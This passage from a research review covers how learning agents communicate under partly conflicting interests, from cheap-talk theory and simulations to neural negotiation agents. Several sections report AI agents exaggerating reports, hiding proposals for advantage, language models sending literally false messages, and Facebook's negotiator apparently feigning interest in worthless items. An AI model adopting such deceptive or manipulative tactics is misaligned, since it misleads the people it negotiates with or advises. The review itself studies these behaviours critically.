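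The "best or second-best" standard is harder to meet at some biases than at others. Just above 0.1 there are four interval codes. Between 0.2 and 0.3 there are only two, one of which is babbling, so any pair that reaches an interval equilibrium will match the best or second-best. It is more telling that the agents transmitted substantial information at nearly all biases where an informative equilibrium existed, even though they started with random estimates and babbling was always available.

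At low biases the agents revealed less than they could have. A separate message for every state is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but the agents used such a code only when the bias was close to zero. By about 0.05 they had switched to 1-2-3, the code that is best just above 0.1. It uses one message for the lowest state, one for the next two and one for the top three. The continuous model divides the states in much the same way at that bias, but in the six-state game the agents could have been completely precise without giving the sender any reason to exaggerate.

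The overall pattern held under many changes to the experiment. Condorelli and Furlan varied the learning rate and how quickly the agents stopped exploring, and agents that explored for longer came closer to the best equilibrium. With nine messages instead of six, the sender learned to avoid the extra ones. With only three, the agents tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium possible. Changing the number of states or the shape of the losses made little difference.

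Condorelli and Furlan also say that their agents resemble people, because people in laboratory versions of the game communicate slightly less than the best equilibrium allows. But in *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) write that human subjects in the same literature frequently communicate too much. Both papers cite a 2006 experimental paper by Cai and Wang whose title begins with "Overcommunication". The comparison with people is therefore doubtful, although both groups agree that people reveal less as interests diverge.

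Agents that keep changing their codes can do better than the best equilibrium. In simulations by Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026, *The Algorithmic Advantage*), a biased sender that learned never settled on one code. Both it and a receiver that always gave the best reply did better than in any Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

### Neural networks on a circle

Machine-learning researchers had reason to doubt that self-interested neural networks would do as well. Cao and colleagues found that such agents failed to use a cheap-talk channel effectively in a negotiation game, and other researchers got only weak results from self-interested agents unless they added a reward for influencing others. According to Noukhovitch and colleagues, these failures had encouraged the belief that only cooperative agents learn to communicate.

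Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this belief with the circle game. The sender's network chose one symbol from a fixed list of 64, 128 or 256, and the receiver's network turned the symbol into an angle. The two networks trained separately, each on its own loss, for about 480,000 rounds. They used seven biases, from 0° (identical interests) to 180° (completely opposed interests) in steps of 30°. Without communication, the expected loss was 90°, so they took any lower loss as evidence that information had passed through the channel.

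The agents communicated even when their interests only partly agreed, without any special reward for doing so. The lowest combined loss the researchers could achieve rose with the bias, and at a bias of about 120° the agents transferred information erratically and in negligible amounts. At 180° the messages were uninformative after some instability early in training.

Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation, but the combined loss is a poor measure of this across different biases. Even with perfect information, the combined loss is at least as large as the bias b, so its minimum rises from 30° to 120° when the bias does. Some of the rise in the combined loss therefore doesn't reflect worse communication. Mutual information, which Condorelli and Furlan use, doesn't have this problem.

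The breakdown at 120° is better evidence. Good messages could still have cut the combined loss from 180° to 120°, and an even split would have given each agent a loss of 60° instead of 90°. The agents achieved almost none of this reduction. But the limit may depend on how they were trained. When agents sent numbers instead of symbols and the sender used the more stable version of its network, they shared the losses fairly evenly at the same bias.

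The circle also differs from the line in having no end, which makes 120° hard to compare with Crawford and Sobel's limit of 0.25. On the line, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, and the sequence ends at 1. If the same rule applied all the way round a circle, each arc would be longer than the one before, so the first arc would have to be longer than itself. Therefore, no code that helps the agents can be an equilibrium at any bias above zero, at least if the receiver has one fixed reply to each message.

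This fits what happened in training. The agents generally never settled on one policy, and Noukhovitch and colleagues measured performance over the last ten of 30 stages of training, while both sides were still adjusting. They say they were studying codes that were still changing rather than looking for equilibria. Their experiment shows that learning agents can keep exchanging useful information when their interests partly conflict. It supports the Crawford-Sobel theory less strongly than Condorelli and Furlan's, which compares each result with equilibria that are known to exist.

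The two teams also selected their results differently. For each bias, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates and network sizes, and averaged each combination's results over five random starts. Their main results come from the combination with the lowest combined loss. These results refute the claim that self-interested networks can't learn to communicate, since a few clear successes are enough for that, but they don't show how often reasonable settings would produce the same outcome. Condorelli and Furlan fixed their main settings before comparing biases and reported all 1,000 runs at each level of bias.

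The failure of communication in the negotiation game remained a puzzle, because the agents also had some interests in common. Noukhovitch and colleagues traced it to an agent that did better when nobody communicated.

### More information does not mean more honesty

In these experiments, closer interests generally led to more informative messages. Neither experiment tested the much stronger claim that closer interests make the messages honest.

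The interval condition limits how many different messages a sender can credibly use, but not how they are worded. At b = 0.05, the sender could describe the top interval accurately as "between 0.467 and 1". It could instead report "0.95" for every state in that interval, which would nearly always be false if taken literally.

To display typical codes, Condorelli and Furlan renumbered their six messages after training so that lower numbers stood for lower states. The codes look like orderly reports because of this renumbering. Their measurements also come from the end of each run, when the receiver had adapted to the sender's behavior, so they don't show how often the sender misled the receiver earlier in the run.

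Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models with no training in the game sent messages that were highly informative but almost all literally false. The researchers gave eight models the sender's role and told them the bias and both agents' payoffs. The models mostly reported the state plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12, a model that saw 0.40 would report 0.52. At that bias, the models revealed about 82% of the information in the state, by the researchers' measure, compared with about 18% in the best equilibrium, which has only two intervals.

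Whether such a report misleads the receiver depends on how the receiver reads it. A receiver that takes 0.52 literally chooses 0.52, which is what the sender wants but 0.12 too high for the receiver. If the receiver knows that the sender adds 0.12, it subtracts that amount and learns the true state. The researchers' receiver was a statistical model fitted to the senders' messages, so it corrected for the exaggeration, and the senders gained nothing by it.

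The three-interval code, by contrast, leaves out most of the detail, but its messages are never false if the sender labels the intervals accurately. A sender with a larger bias may therefore send messages that are less informative but no less truthful.

More information need not leave the receiver better off either. In one variant of their experiment, Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones. The agents still communicated, but the receiver earned a lower average reward than it would have under babbling, while the sender earned a higher one. The sender was manipulating the receiver, which should be impossible in equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect it happened because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from. However, choosing among equally good actions could not by itself reduce the receiver's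 reward below the babbling level, so some of its actions must have been worse than the best available.

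## Whether learning reaches and keeps informative messages

Neither agent has a reason to leave an informative equilibrium, but learning agents may not reach one, because they can get stuck on a worse code first. They may also fail to stay at one, because while they are learning they keep experimenting and their estimates fluctuate. They therefore never play the equilibrium strategies exactly, and small deviations can die out or grow.

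Condorelli and Furlan's two learners mostly settled on an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues proved that a similar sender almost never settles if the receiver always gives the best reply and the sender's and receiver's interests differ by more than a small amount.

### One learner and a receiver that always gives the best reply

Calvano and colleagues have in mind a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts. The state is one of K evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the losses are those of the Crawford-Sobel model. The sender uses Q-learning, which here means that it updates estimates of each message's reward much as Condorelli and Furlan's agents do. Unlike those agents, it never completely stops trying messages with low estimates.

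The receiver knows how often the sender currently uses each message in each state, so it replies to each message with the average state in which the sender sends it. It does not try to teach the sender by punishing bad messages, because the receiver is one host among many and has no noticeable effect on the sender's algorithm.

Suppose the bias is zero and the sender starts by babbling, sending every message with equal probability in every state. The receiver then always chooses 0.5. If the sender's estimate for one message in state 0.2 rises slightly by chance, the sender uses that message more often in that state, and the receiver's reply to it drops just below 0.5. The lower reply is better for the sender in all the low states and worse in all the high ones, so the sender uses the message more in low states and less in high ones, and the reply falls further. Babbling is an equilibrium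 only while the messages are exactly uninformative, and in this case any chance deviation starts to make them informative.

This depends on a receiver that notices very faint patterns and acts on them at once. The recruiter in Lin and colleagues' experiment had to learn from its own rewards and ended up ignoring the letters.

Babbling is not the only equilibrium that this sender abandons. Calvano and colleagues proved that when exploration is rare, the sender can settle only on equilibria with three properties:

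- The states that share a message are neighbors, with no gaps between them.
- The middle state, 0.5, does not share its messages with any other state.
- Neighboring groups of states differ in size by at most one state.

The second property arises because the receiver replies with 0.5 to a message that the sender uses only when experimenting, since such a message carries no information. That reply is ideal for a sender in the middle state, so the sender learns to use the message there.

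The third property rules out some codes that are equilibria. If a group of five states lies next to a group of three, the state in the larger group that borders the smaller one is equally far from both replies. The sender is then indifferent between the two messages in that state, which an equilibrium allows because switching gains nothing. But an indifferent learner uses both messages. The border state therefore sends the larger group's message less often, which moves the reply to that message away from the border state, and the sender comes to prefer the other message there.

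These restrictions guarantee a minimum level of communication. Calvano and colleagues measure communication as the share of the loss under babbling that the messages remove, so babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1. With 21 states, any code the sender settles on must score at least 0.98. This minimum rises toward 1 as the number of states grows.

Of the 2,000 simulations, 1,000 started from babbling and 1,000 from full revelation, and all of them settled. Scores ranged from 0.980, the theoretical minimum, to 0.995 in the runs that started from babbling, and from 0.985 to 0.997 in those that started from full revelation.

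A score of 0.98 can fall well short of full revelation. The worst permitted code for 21 states, which can be worked out by hand, reveals the middle state and its two neighbors, then divides the rest on each side into groups of two, three and four. It has only nine distinct meanings and carries about 3.0 of a possible 4.4 bits. It scores so well because the loss is the square of the error, so confusing neighboring states adds little to the loss. Even three equally wide groups would score about 0.89.

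### Why exploration prevents full revelation

The agents in these runs had identical interests, and half of the runs began with a perfect code, but none ended with one. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration.

Suppose the sender reports the exact state in 90% of rounds and experiments with a random message in the other 10%. When the receiver sees "0.10", it can't tell whether the sender is experimenting, so it replies with 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the state is in fact 0.10, this reply is too high for both of them. If the sender says "0.05" instead, the reply is 0.095, which is much closer to the true state. The sender therefore learns to exaggerate to correct for the receiver's caution, even though their interests don't conflict.

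In the lowest state, the sender has no lower message to switch to, so neighboring states come to share that state's message. In the highest state, the sender has no higher message to switch to, so the largest groups of states sharing a message form at the two ends.

In this example, exaggeration no longer benefits the sender once it experiments in less than about 5% of rounds. Full revelation is then stable, and the simulated sender eventually reduced its random messages to 0.1%. But it had learned its groups earlier, while it was exploring heavily. Those groups are also an equilibrium when exploration is low, so the sender kept them.

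When the researchers reduced exploration very slowly, the sender nearly always escaped and found the fully revealing code. Similarly, Condorelli and Furlan's agents came closer to the best equilibrium when they explored for longer. But in Calvano and colleagues' simulations with a bias, where the sender's and receiver's interests differ, slowing the decline in exploration eventually reduced the sender's payoff. A designer who doesn't know whether the algorithm's objective matches its users' interests can't choose an exploration schedule that suits both cases.

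### Messages that keep inflating

With 21 states, a bias below 0.025 is too small to change the sender's incentives. Calvano and colleagues proved that the probability of settling near any Crawford-Sobel equilibrium is zero when the bias is above that level.

The trouble again comes from spare messages. At a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium in the continuous model has two messages, one for states below 0.3 and one for the rest, with replies of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees 0.4 wants a reply of 0.5. Its regular message gets 0.65, but a message used only for experimenting gets exactly 0.5, so the sender switches to that one. In the standard theory, this problem doesn't arise because the receiver can interpret an unused message in any way that preserves the equilibrium, for example as a synonym for a used one. But a sender that keeps exploring sends every message now and then, so the receiver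 has a definite best reply to each.

The sender could also use the spare messages as synonyms. Calvano and colleagues showed that this is unstable too, because any small difference between two synonyms grows.

In simulations by Calvano and colleagues with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared one or more stable messages. Below a cutoff state, the sender kept changing which message it used. In each state it learned to send the message for a higher state, since this brought a higher reply. In the higher state it then switched to another message to avoid being confused with the lower one. Eventually the sender used the message for the lowest state only when experimenting, so the receiver's reply to it drifted toward 0.5. The sender then began using that message in states near the middle, and the rotation continued. Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator".

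The messages were still highly informative. At any moment the sender used a nearly separate message for each state below the cutoff, and the receiver had learned which state each message currently stood for. On average, both agents did better than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium, and by the same amount, because the sender's average loss is b² above the receiver's in both cases.

The sender never gains from inflating its messages, because each time it uses the message for a higher state, the receiver adjusts before the next round. The inflation therefore does not systematically mislead the receiver. A slower receiver would interpret each message in its old sense and choose too high an action until it caught up. Calvano and colleagues did not study that case, but they suspect that communication would be less informative and might collapse into babbling.

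### Why two learners settled down

Condorelli and Furlan's experiment used the same losses but differed in other ways.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Both agents | The sender |
| Receiver's speed | Same as the sender's | Immediate best reply |
| Exploration | Fades to zero | Falls to a small constant rate |
| Result with a bias | Usually an equilibrium | Endless cycling |

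The number of states does not explain the difference, because Condorelli and Furlan's agents also settled in the six-state game, where the proof that no equilibrium is stable applies to every bias above 0.1. At a bias of 0.25, for example, a sender that sees 0.2 wants 0.45 but gets 0.6 in the only informative interval code. It would abandon the code if a spare message got it 0.5, which is closer to what it wants.

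Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learned its replies by trial and error, with no built-in reason to answer a redundant message with 0.5. They note that the replies it learned for redundant messages gave the sender no incentive to send those messages. As exploration faded, the sender stopped sending them, so the receiver's replies to them could no longer change. Fading exploration also tends to halt learning, but that alone wouldn't explain why most runs stopped at an equilibrium.

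The two results are therefore compatible, and fading exploration is probably the main reason they differ, though neither team changed one feature at a time to check. Calvano and colleagues showed that their results still hold when the receiver learns instead of having perfect knowledge, provided that its learning becomes ever faster relative to the sender's. Their proof doesn't cover two agents that learn at the same speed.

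### Populations of senders and receivers

Evolutionary models replace the two agents with a population of senders and a population of receivers, each with a mix of strategies. In the most common version, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of its population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith had earlier searched random games and found informative equilibria. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (2015), they used this model to test whether populations reach those equilibria. For each of ten levels of common interest, they generated 1,500 games with three states, three messages and three actions, and ran each game 1,000 times, each time from a random mixture of strategies. They counted a run as communication if the receivers' actions still carried information about the state at the end.

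The share of such runs rose steadily with common interest. It also had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium in Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's earlier search. For these games, that share was therefore a good predictor of how often communication would evolve at each level of common interest.

They were a poor guide to what happened when the two sides ranked the actions in exactly opposite orders. A small minority of those runs still transmitted information after 1,000 units of time, but none was approaching an informative equilibrium, even in games that had one. Most of them cycled. In one such game, senders used message 1 in state 3 and sometimes in state 2, and never in state 1. Receivers answered it with action 1 or action 2. The payoffs, with the sender's first, were:

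| | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
| Action 2 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |

When message 1 mostly meant state 3, receivers did better with action 2, so that response spread. Senders in state 2 could then earn 99 by sending message 1, so more of them did. Once the message often meant state 2, receivers moved to action 1. Senders in state 2 then got nothing from the message and stopped sending it, so it mostly meant state 3 again. Throughout this cycle, the receivers' actions carried between 0.67 and 0.69 bits of information about the state, partly because message 1 always ruled out state 1.

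Opposed rankings still allow outcomes that are better for both sides on average. Elliott Wagner's *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012) excludes such outcomes by studying signaling games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, describes Wagner's result. Such a game has no informative equilibrium, but the populations need not approach an equilibrium and can instead follow a chaotic path along which messages carry varying amounts of information.

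These exceptions may be fragile. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added a small rate of random mutation between strategies, communication disappeared from every game with fully opposed rankings. One of their chaotic runs had repeatedly produced perfectly informative messages, but only because strategies could recover from shares of the population far below one in ten billion. When they treated such rare strategies as extinct, perfectly informative messages no longer appeared. Real populations and groups of computer agents are finite and somewhat random, so the cycles are better evidence about the model than about what opposed agents will usually do.

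### How population size and speed matter

*When Less is More* shows how much a finite population can change the outcome. In its coin-toss game, the sender wins if the receiver guesses wrong. Let x be the share of senders that lie and y the share of receivers that believe. Write g for the difference between winning and losing for a sender, and h for the same difference for a receiver. Apart from a common factor that sets the timescale, the replicator dynamics are

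rate of change of x = g x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

rate of change of y = −h y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Lying spreads while most receivers believe messages, but belief declines once most senders lie. In an infinite population, this produces an endless cycle in which liars increase, then disbelievers, then truth-tellers, then believers, and then liars again.

In a finite population of senders and receivers who copy more successful peers, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side. The side with more at stake changes faster and is usually the first to be left with a single strategy. If all the senders become truth-tellers, the receivers learn to believe them and win every round from then on. In large populations the slower side is almost certain to win, and if both sides change at the same speed, they have equal chances.

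All of these final states are fully informative, even if every sender lies. The two sides compete only over whether receivers end up reading the messages correctly. The slower side's win is permanent only because the model has no mutation. With mutation, a single new liar among truthful senders would do well against trusting receivers and could restart the contest.

Small populations can also favor honest signaling when it is not an equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game much like the seller and buyer's, in which the sender prefers the "high" action in both states and the receiver prefers it only in the high state, which has probability 0.4. In equilibrium the receiver always chooses "low", and the average payoff is 0.48 for the sender and 0.6 for the receiver. Honest signals would raise these averages to 0.88 and 1, but a sender that exploited a trusting receiver would average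 1.

In the simulated population, individuals played both roles, successful strategies spread one individual at a time, and mutations were very rare. The population spent 57% of its time signaling perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. This is because moving from no communication to honesty raises the sender's payoff by 0.40, while moving from honesty to exploitation raises it by only 0.12. A mutant is more likely to take over when its advantage is larger, so the population becomes honest more easily than it stops being honest. The effect weakens as the population grows.

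### What the proofs assume

The proofs that learning settles down mostly rely on both sides receiving the same payoff. A change in strategy that helps one side then also helps the other, so average payoff tends to rise until the agents reach a resting point, and they can't cycle. When their interests differ, this argument no longer rules out cycling.

Learners that share a reward don't always settle on a good code either. The urn learners have been proven to reach a perfect code only in the two-door game with equal odds. In larger games, they can get stuck using two messages for one state and one message for two others, which leaves no unused message to repair the code.

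Unequal odds cause a different problem in the replicator dynamics. If the prize is usually on the left, some populations end with receivers that open the left door whatever they hear. Huttegger and colleagues report that mutation can restore communication, depending on how often receivers mutate compared with senders. If receivers mutate at least as often, almost all populations reach a nearly perfect code. If they mutate much less often, nearly all receivers may still open the left door whatever they hear.

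Calvano and colleagues' proofs cover any starting strategy, including babbling, but they restrict how the sender learns. Its learning rate αₜ in round t must satisfy

Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

so that the updates remain large enough in total to reach any strategy but shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. The sender must also keep exploring at a small rate ε, and its tendency to choose slightly inferior messages, measured by a "temperature" τ, must become small even compared with ε².

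The simulations didn't meet these conditions. They used a constant learning rate of 0.05, for which the second sum is infinite, and final values of τ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, which make τ a hundred times larger than ε². The worst simulated run still matched the predicted minimum of 98%, and every run with a bias cycled. This suggests that the results hold under broader conditions than the proofs require, at least for senders that store a separate estimate for every state and message. None of these theorems applies to neural networks, in which a change made for one state also affects behavior in others.

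## Why agents that gain nothing from talking learn to say nothing

Cheap talk was almost the whole task for the learners described so far. In 2018, Cao and colleagues instead had pairs of neural networks divide a pool of goods, and let them exchange cheap-talk messages as they bargained. Self-interested agents bargained well when they could see each other's offers, but made no use of the messages.

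### The negotiation game

The goods are peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game starts with a random pool of zero to five of each item, and each agent privately learns how much it values one of each, from 0 to 10. The agents then take turns. On its turn, an agent either proposes how many of each item it will keep or accepts the other agent's latest proposal, which ends the game. The proposer then gets what it asked for and the other agent gets the rest. Both earn nothing if they run out of turns or if the accepted proposal is for more than the pool contains.

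In one game between self-interested agents, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2.

| Turn | Proposer | Peppers, cherries and strawberries it asks for | A's reward if accepted | B's reward if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 |
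| 3 | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 |
| 4 | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 |

The first proposal was invalid because there was only one strawberry. Between turns 2 and 4, B gave up a cherry that was worth 3 to B and 7 to A. The last division gives the pair 72 of a possible 77 points.

The agents had two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding, since an agent was held to the division it proposed if the other accepted. The second carried strings of arbitrary symbols and was cheap talk. The agents played with one channel open, with both or with neither. When the proposal channel was closed, they still made proposals and the accepted one still determined their rewards, but each had to accept or refuse a division it couldn't see.

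The number of turns varied at random between four and ten. In an earlier version with exactly ten turns, A could wait until turn 9 and make a lopsided offer, which B then had to accept or get nothing.

### What the agents learned

Cao and colleagues trained each self-interested agent on its own reward and each prosocial agent on the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the pair's combined reward as a share of the maximum possible, averaged over 20 training runs.

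| What the agents could see | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Free messages | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |

When self-interested agents could see each other's proposals, they divided the goods about equally, and each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Adding free messages made no difference. When they could send only free messages, one agent or the other took everything, apparently at random, and the messages were mostly a single symbol.

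The self-interested agents that couldn't see proposals scored 0.75, only slightly better than giving the whole pool to one agent. An item is worth 5 on average to any one agent, and the higher of the two agents' values averages about 6.8, so giving one agent everything earns about 73% of the maximum.

Prosocial agents scored 0.95 without any channel, so messages could add little, and the free messages raised the score to 0.99. A simple rule explains most of the 0.95. If one agent keeps every item it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest, the pair earns about 93% of the maximum without exchanging any information.

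ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), an early attempt to reproduce the experiment, didn't find even this gain. Its prosocial agents scored about 0.83 with free messages alone and at least 0.90 with no channel, though these figures were preliminary and the runs with messages varied a lot. A conflict of interest can't explain the lower score, because agents that share a reward lose nothing by being understood. They could also have ignored the channel, so the lower score means they had not learned the game well.

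### Why free messages were no use

Cao and colleagues attributed the self-interested agents' silence to their diverging interests. They cited Crawford and Sobel as finding that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests differ by a finite amount. This overstates the theorem, which allows coarse messages when bias is moderate.

They also suspected it mattered that the agents couldn't remember earlier games. In a repeated game, an agent could punish a partner whose accepted proposal didn't match its words. That may well help, but Condorelli and Furlan's learners couldn't remember earlier rounds either, and they communicated despite a conflict of interest.

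The rules of the game suggest a more specific reason. When proposals are hidden, a self-interested agent has no reason to leave behind anything it values, because the other agent can't see the offer before accepting it. If it learned to announce generous offers, it would do even better by announcing one while asking for everything, so its announcements would become uninformative, like the seller's "good". If it instead said what it values, the listener would have no use for the information, because the listener also does best by asking for everything.

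Visible proposals solve the first problem because they are binding, but they give agents little reason to send extra messages. An agent that revealed its exact values would help its opponent work out the smallest offer the agent would accept.

Agents may ask for everything even when they know each other's values completely. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, removed the messages and made all values public. Both agents bid between 0 and 5 for each item at the same time, and if the bids for an item add up to more than 5, they split it in proportion to their bids. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents bid 5 for their favorite and 1 for the other item, each earns 4.33. If both bid 5 for both items, each earns only 3. But an agent that bids 5 for both items earns 4.67 if its opponent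 still bids 5 and 1. Ordinary self-interested learners ended up bidding high for every item. Messages about values could not have helped them, since the values were already public.

### One agent did better in silence

Noukhovitch and colleagues, who ran the circle experiment, also re-examined the negotiation game. They couldn't reproduce one of the original results, which is another reason not to rely on small differences between the scores. They also looked at each agent's performance separately, which a combined score doesn't show, and found that one agent dominated the bargaining.

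In a further test, the agents could mask their proposals. The agent that already dominated hid its entire proposal, while the other revealed its own. Proposals have a fixed meaning in this game, so the agents did not have to invent a code to be understood. The weaker agent's openness is evidence that the training method could produce communication. The dominant agent therefore seems to have learned to hide its proposal because doing so benefited it.

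The researchers then slightly changed the rule for ending the game. Under the new rule, both agents gained from communicating, and they did so even though they were still competitors. Agents therefore don't have to share a reward to communicate. The experiments support a weaker condition, that each side must be able to do better with communication than without it. The same comparison is also used to test for manipulation, but here it predicts whether agents will talk at all.

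This happens because either agent alone can make the channel useless. If one of them gets more reward without communication, it tends to learn not to communicate, no matter how much the other would gain from talking.

However, mutual gain is not enough to sustain communication if one agent can gain even more by exploiting it. The seller and the buyer would both gain from honest descriptions, but the seller earns still more by calling a bad item "good". The evidence from the negotiation game is also limited, because a new rule for ending the game changes the agents' bargaining positions as well as what they gain from talking.

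### When only the receiver gains

The condition can fail in a variant of the two-door game where the receiver may also leave both doors closed. The receiver earns 1 for opening the correct door, loses 2 for opening the wrong one and gets 0 for opening neither. The sender earns 2 if the receiver opens neither door, 1 if it opens the correct one and 0 if it opens the wrong one.

Without information, the receiver would lose 0.5 on average by opening a door, so it leaves both closed. The sender then earns 2 and the receiver 0. If the sender reveals where the prize is, each earns 1, so only the receiver gains from communication.

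The condition predicts that agents will say nothing, but with only two symbols the honest code is an equilibrium. Suppose the prize is on the left and the receiver opens the left door after X and the right door after Y. The sender earns 1 by sending X and 0 by sending Y, so it sends X. It would be better off if both symbols lost their meaning, but it would first have to send wrong symbols and earn less until the receiver stopped trusting them. An agent that repeats what brought it reward won't keep sending symbols that earn it less.

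A third symbol, Z, changes the outcome. While the sender is experimenting, it sends Z about equally often whichever door hides the prize. Because Z then carries no information, the receiver learns to respond to it by leaving both doors closed. This earns the sender 2, so it starts sending Z all the time. The receiver keeps the doors closed as long as the prize is behind each door no more than two-thirds of the times Z is sent. In this game, the sender learns to reveal nothing only if it has a message that the receiver already treats as meaningless.

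The exploited senders on the circle are evidence that the condition doesn't hold for every learner. But a more stable network made them much rarer, so the condition describes capable learners better than poor ones.

### Silence, deception and failure to learn

A sender that benefits from keeping the receiver uninformed can stay silent instead of deceiving it. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) models silence and deception separately. Before choosing whether to cooperate or defect, each player either sends a cooperative signal or stays silent. There are eight strategies, each specifying whether to signal, what to do if the other player signals and what to do if it doesn't. One strategy is to stay silent and always cooperate. Another is to signal cooperation and always defect, which misleads any player that has learned to trust the signal.

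The self-interested negotiators didn't deceive each other with their free messages. An agent can't move the other toward a false belief by sending the same symbol in every situation or by always hiding its proposal. Hiding would become deceptive if the other agent had learned from past games that hidden offers were usually generous, and the hiding agent profited from that expectation.

Measures of positive signaling and positive listening, which Garrido-Merchán recommends using together, show whether agents are communicating. It is harder to tell whether silent agents have learned not to talk or have failed to learn how, because the channel goes unused in both cases and the measures don't show why.

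Both high and low rewards can be misleading. In ASAPP Research's reproduction, self-interested agents with both channels open scored about 0.25 at first. After the programmers reduced the bonuses that encourage random behavior during training, the score reached at least 0.80 and was still rising. The low score under the first setting came from a training problem, but it could have been mistaken for the effect of a conflict of interest.

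A higher reward with a channel than without one doesn't prove that the agents are communicating either. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that adding a channel also adds network capacity, which can improve learning even if the agents never use the channel to communicate.

Changing the incentives is more informative, as the masking test and the new ending rule showed. Researchers could also start bargaining agents with a working code, as Calvano and colleagues did with their sender. If the agents keep the code, they were silent earlier because they had failed to find one. If they abandon it even with little random exploration to disrupt it, they have learned that talking gains them nothing.

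## Negotiating agents that misstate what they want

The bargaining agents in Cao and colleagues' game started with meaningless symbols, and the self-interested ones never found a use for them. An agent that starts with English, however, can mislead its partner with its first message, because a person who reads "I'd like the books" already assumes that the writer values the books.

### Why it can pay to ask for something worthless

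Suppose two agents have to divide four books, two hats and a ball, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree. The first agent values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The second values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. Neither knows the other's values.

| What the first agent keeps | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the ball | 10 | 2 |
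| Both hats | 10 | 6 |
| One hat | 5 | 8 |

If the first agent asks only for both hats, the second may insist on a concession before it agrees. The first agent can then give up only a hat, which would lose it 5 points. If it starts by asking for the books as well, it can give them up later without losing any points. The second agent sees its own share rise from 2 to 6 and may believe its partner has made a sacrifice.

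The tactic depends on that belief. A partner that knew the books were worthless to the first agent could still insist on getting a hat. If agents routinely asked for things they didn't value, their partners would learn to ignore such requests, much as the buyer stopped believing the word "good". Asking for too much at the start may also make the partner walk away.

In one negotiation from an experiment in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a neural network offered a person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them, although it was worth 2 points. This was the only plainly false statement in the exchange. The network then asked for only the hats, and the person agreed.

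### What Facebook's negotiators learned

Lewis and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook's AI research laboratory, collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of people recruited online. Each pair divided a pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each person's values for the whole pool added up to 10 points, and no division could give both people all 10. The people reached a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

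The network first learned to imitate these conversations by predicting each next word. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so the researchers tried two remedies. In reward training, the network negotiated with a frozen copy of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to use words that led to higher scores. The researchers kept the copy frozen because the agents' language drifted from English when both learned. In planning by simulation, the network drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation could continue to its end after each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

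The table gives average scores, with the agent's first. Negotiations that ended without a deal count as 0.

| Version of the agent | Against the imitation-only agent | Against people | Share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 77% |
| With reward training | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72% |
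| With both | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57% |

The agent with both remedies outscored its human partners but earned slightly less than the imitation-only agent had earned with people. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. That worked on the simulated partner, but many people preferred to leave with nothing. The agent and the person together averaged 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the imitation-only agent and its human partner.

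There is much less evidence that the agents learned to deceive. Lewis and colleagues write that they found "numerous cases" of an agent feigning interest in a worthless item and later conceding it, but they don't give a count. Their one example, the negotiation over the hats, fits that description, but it would also fit an agent that opens every negotiation by asking for nearly everything. In another of their examples, the same version of the agent valued the balls at 0, honestly offered them to its partner in its first message, and still scored 10.

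The agents also tended to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such words usually came at the end of the human conversations, when the other person rarely kept bargaining, so the agent's simulations predicted that its offer would succeed. This is a clearer case of reward favoring words because of their established meaning. People found the habit frustrating, but it probably misled them only briefly, since the counteroffer followed in the same message.

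### Did the agent invent the tactic?

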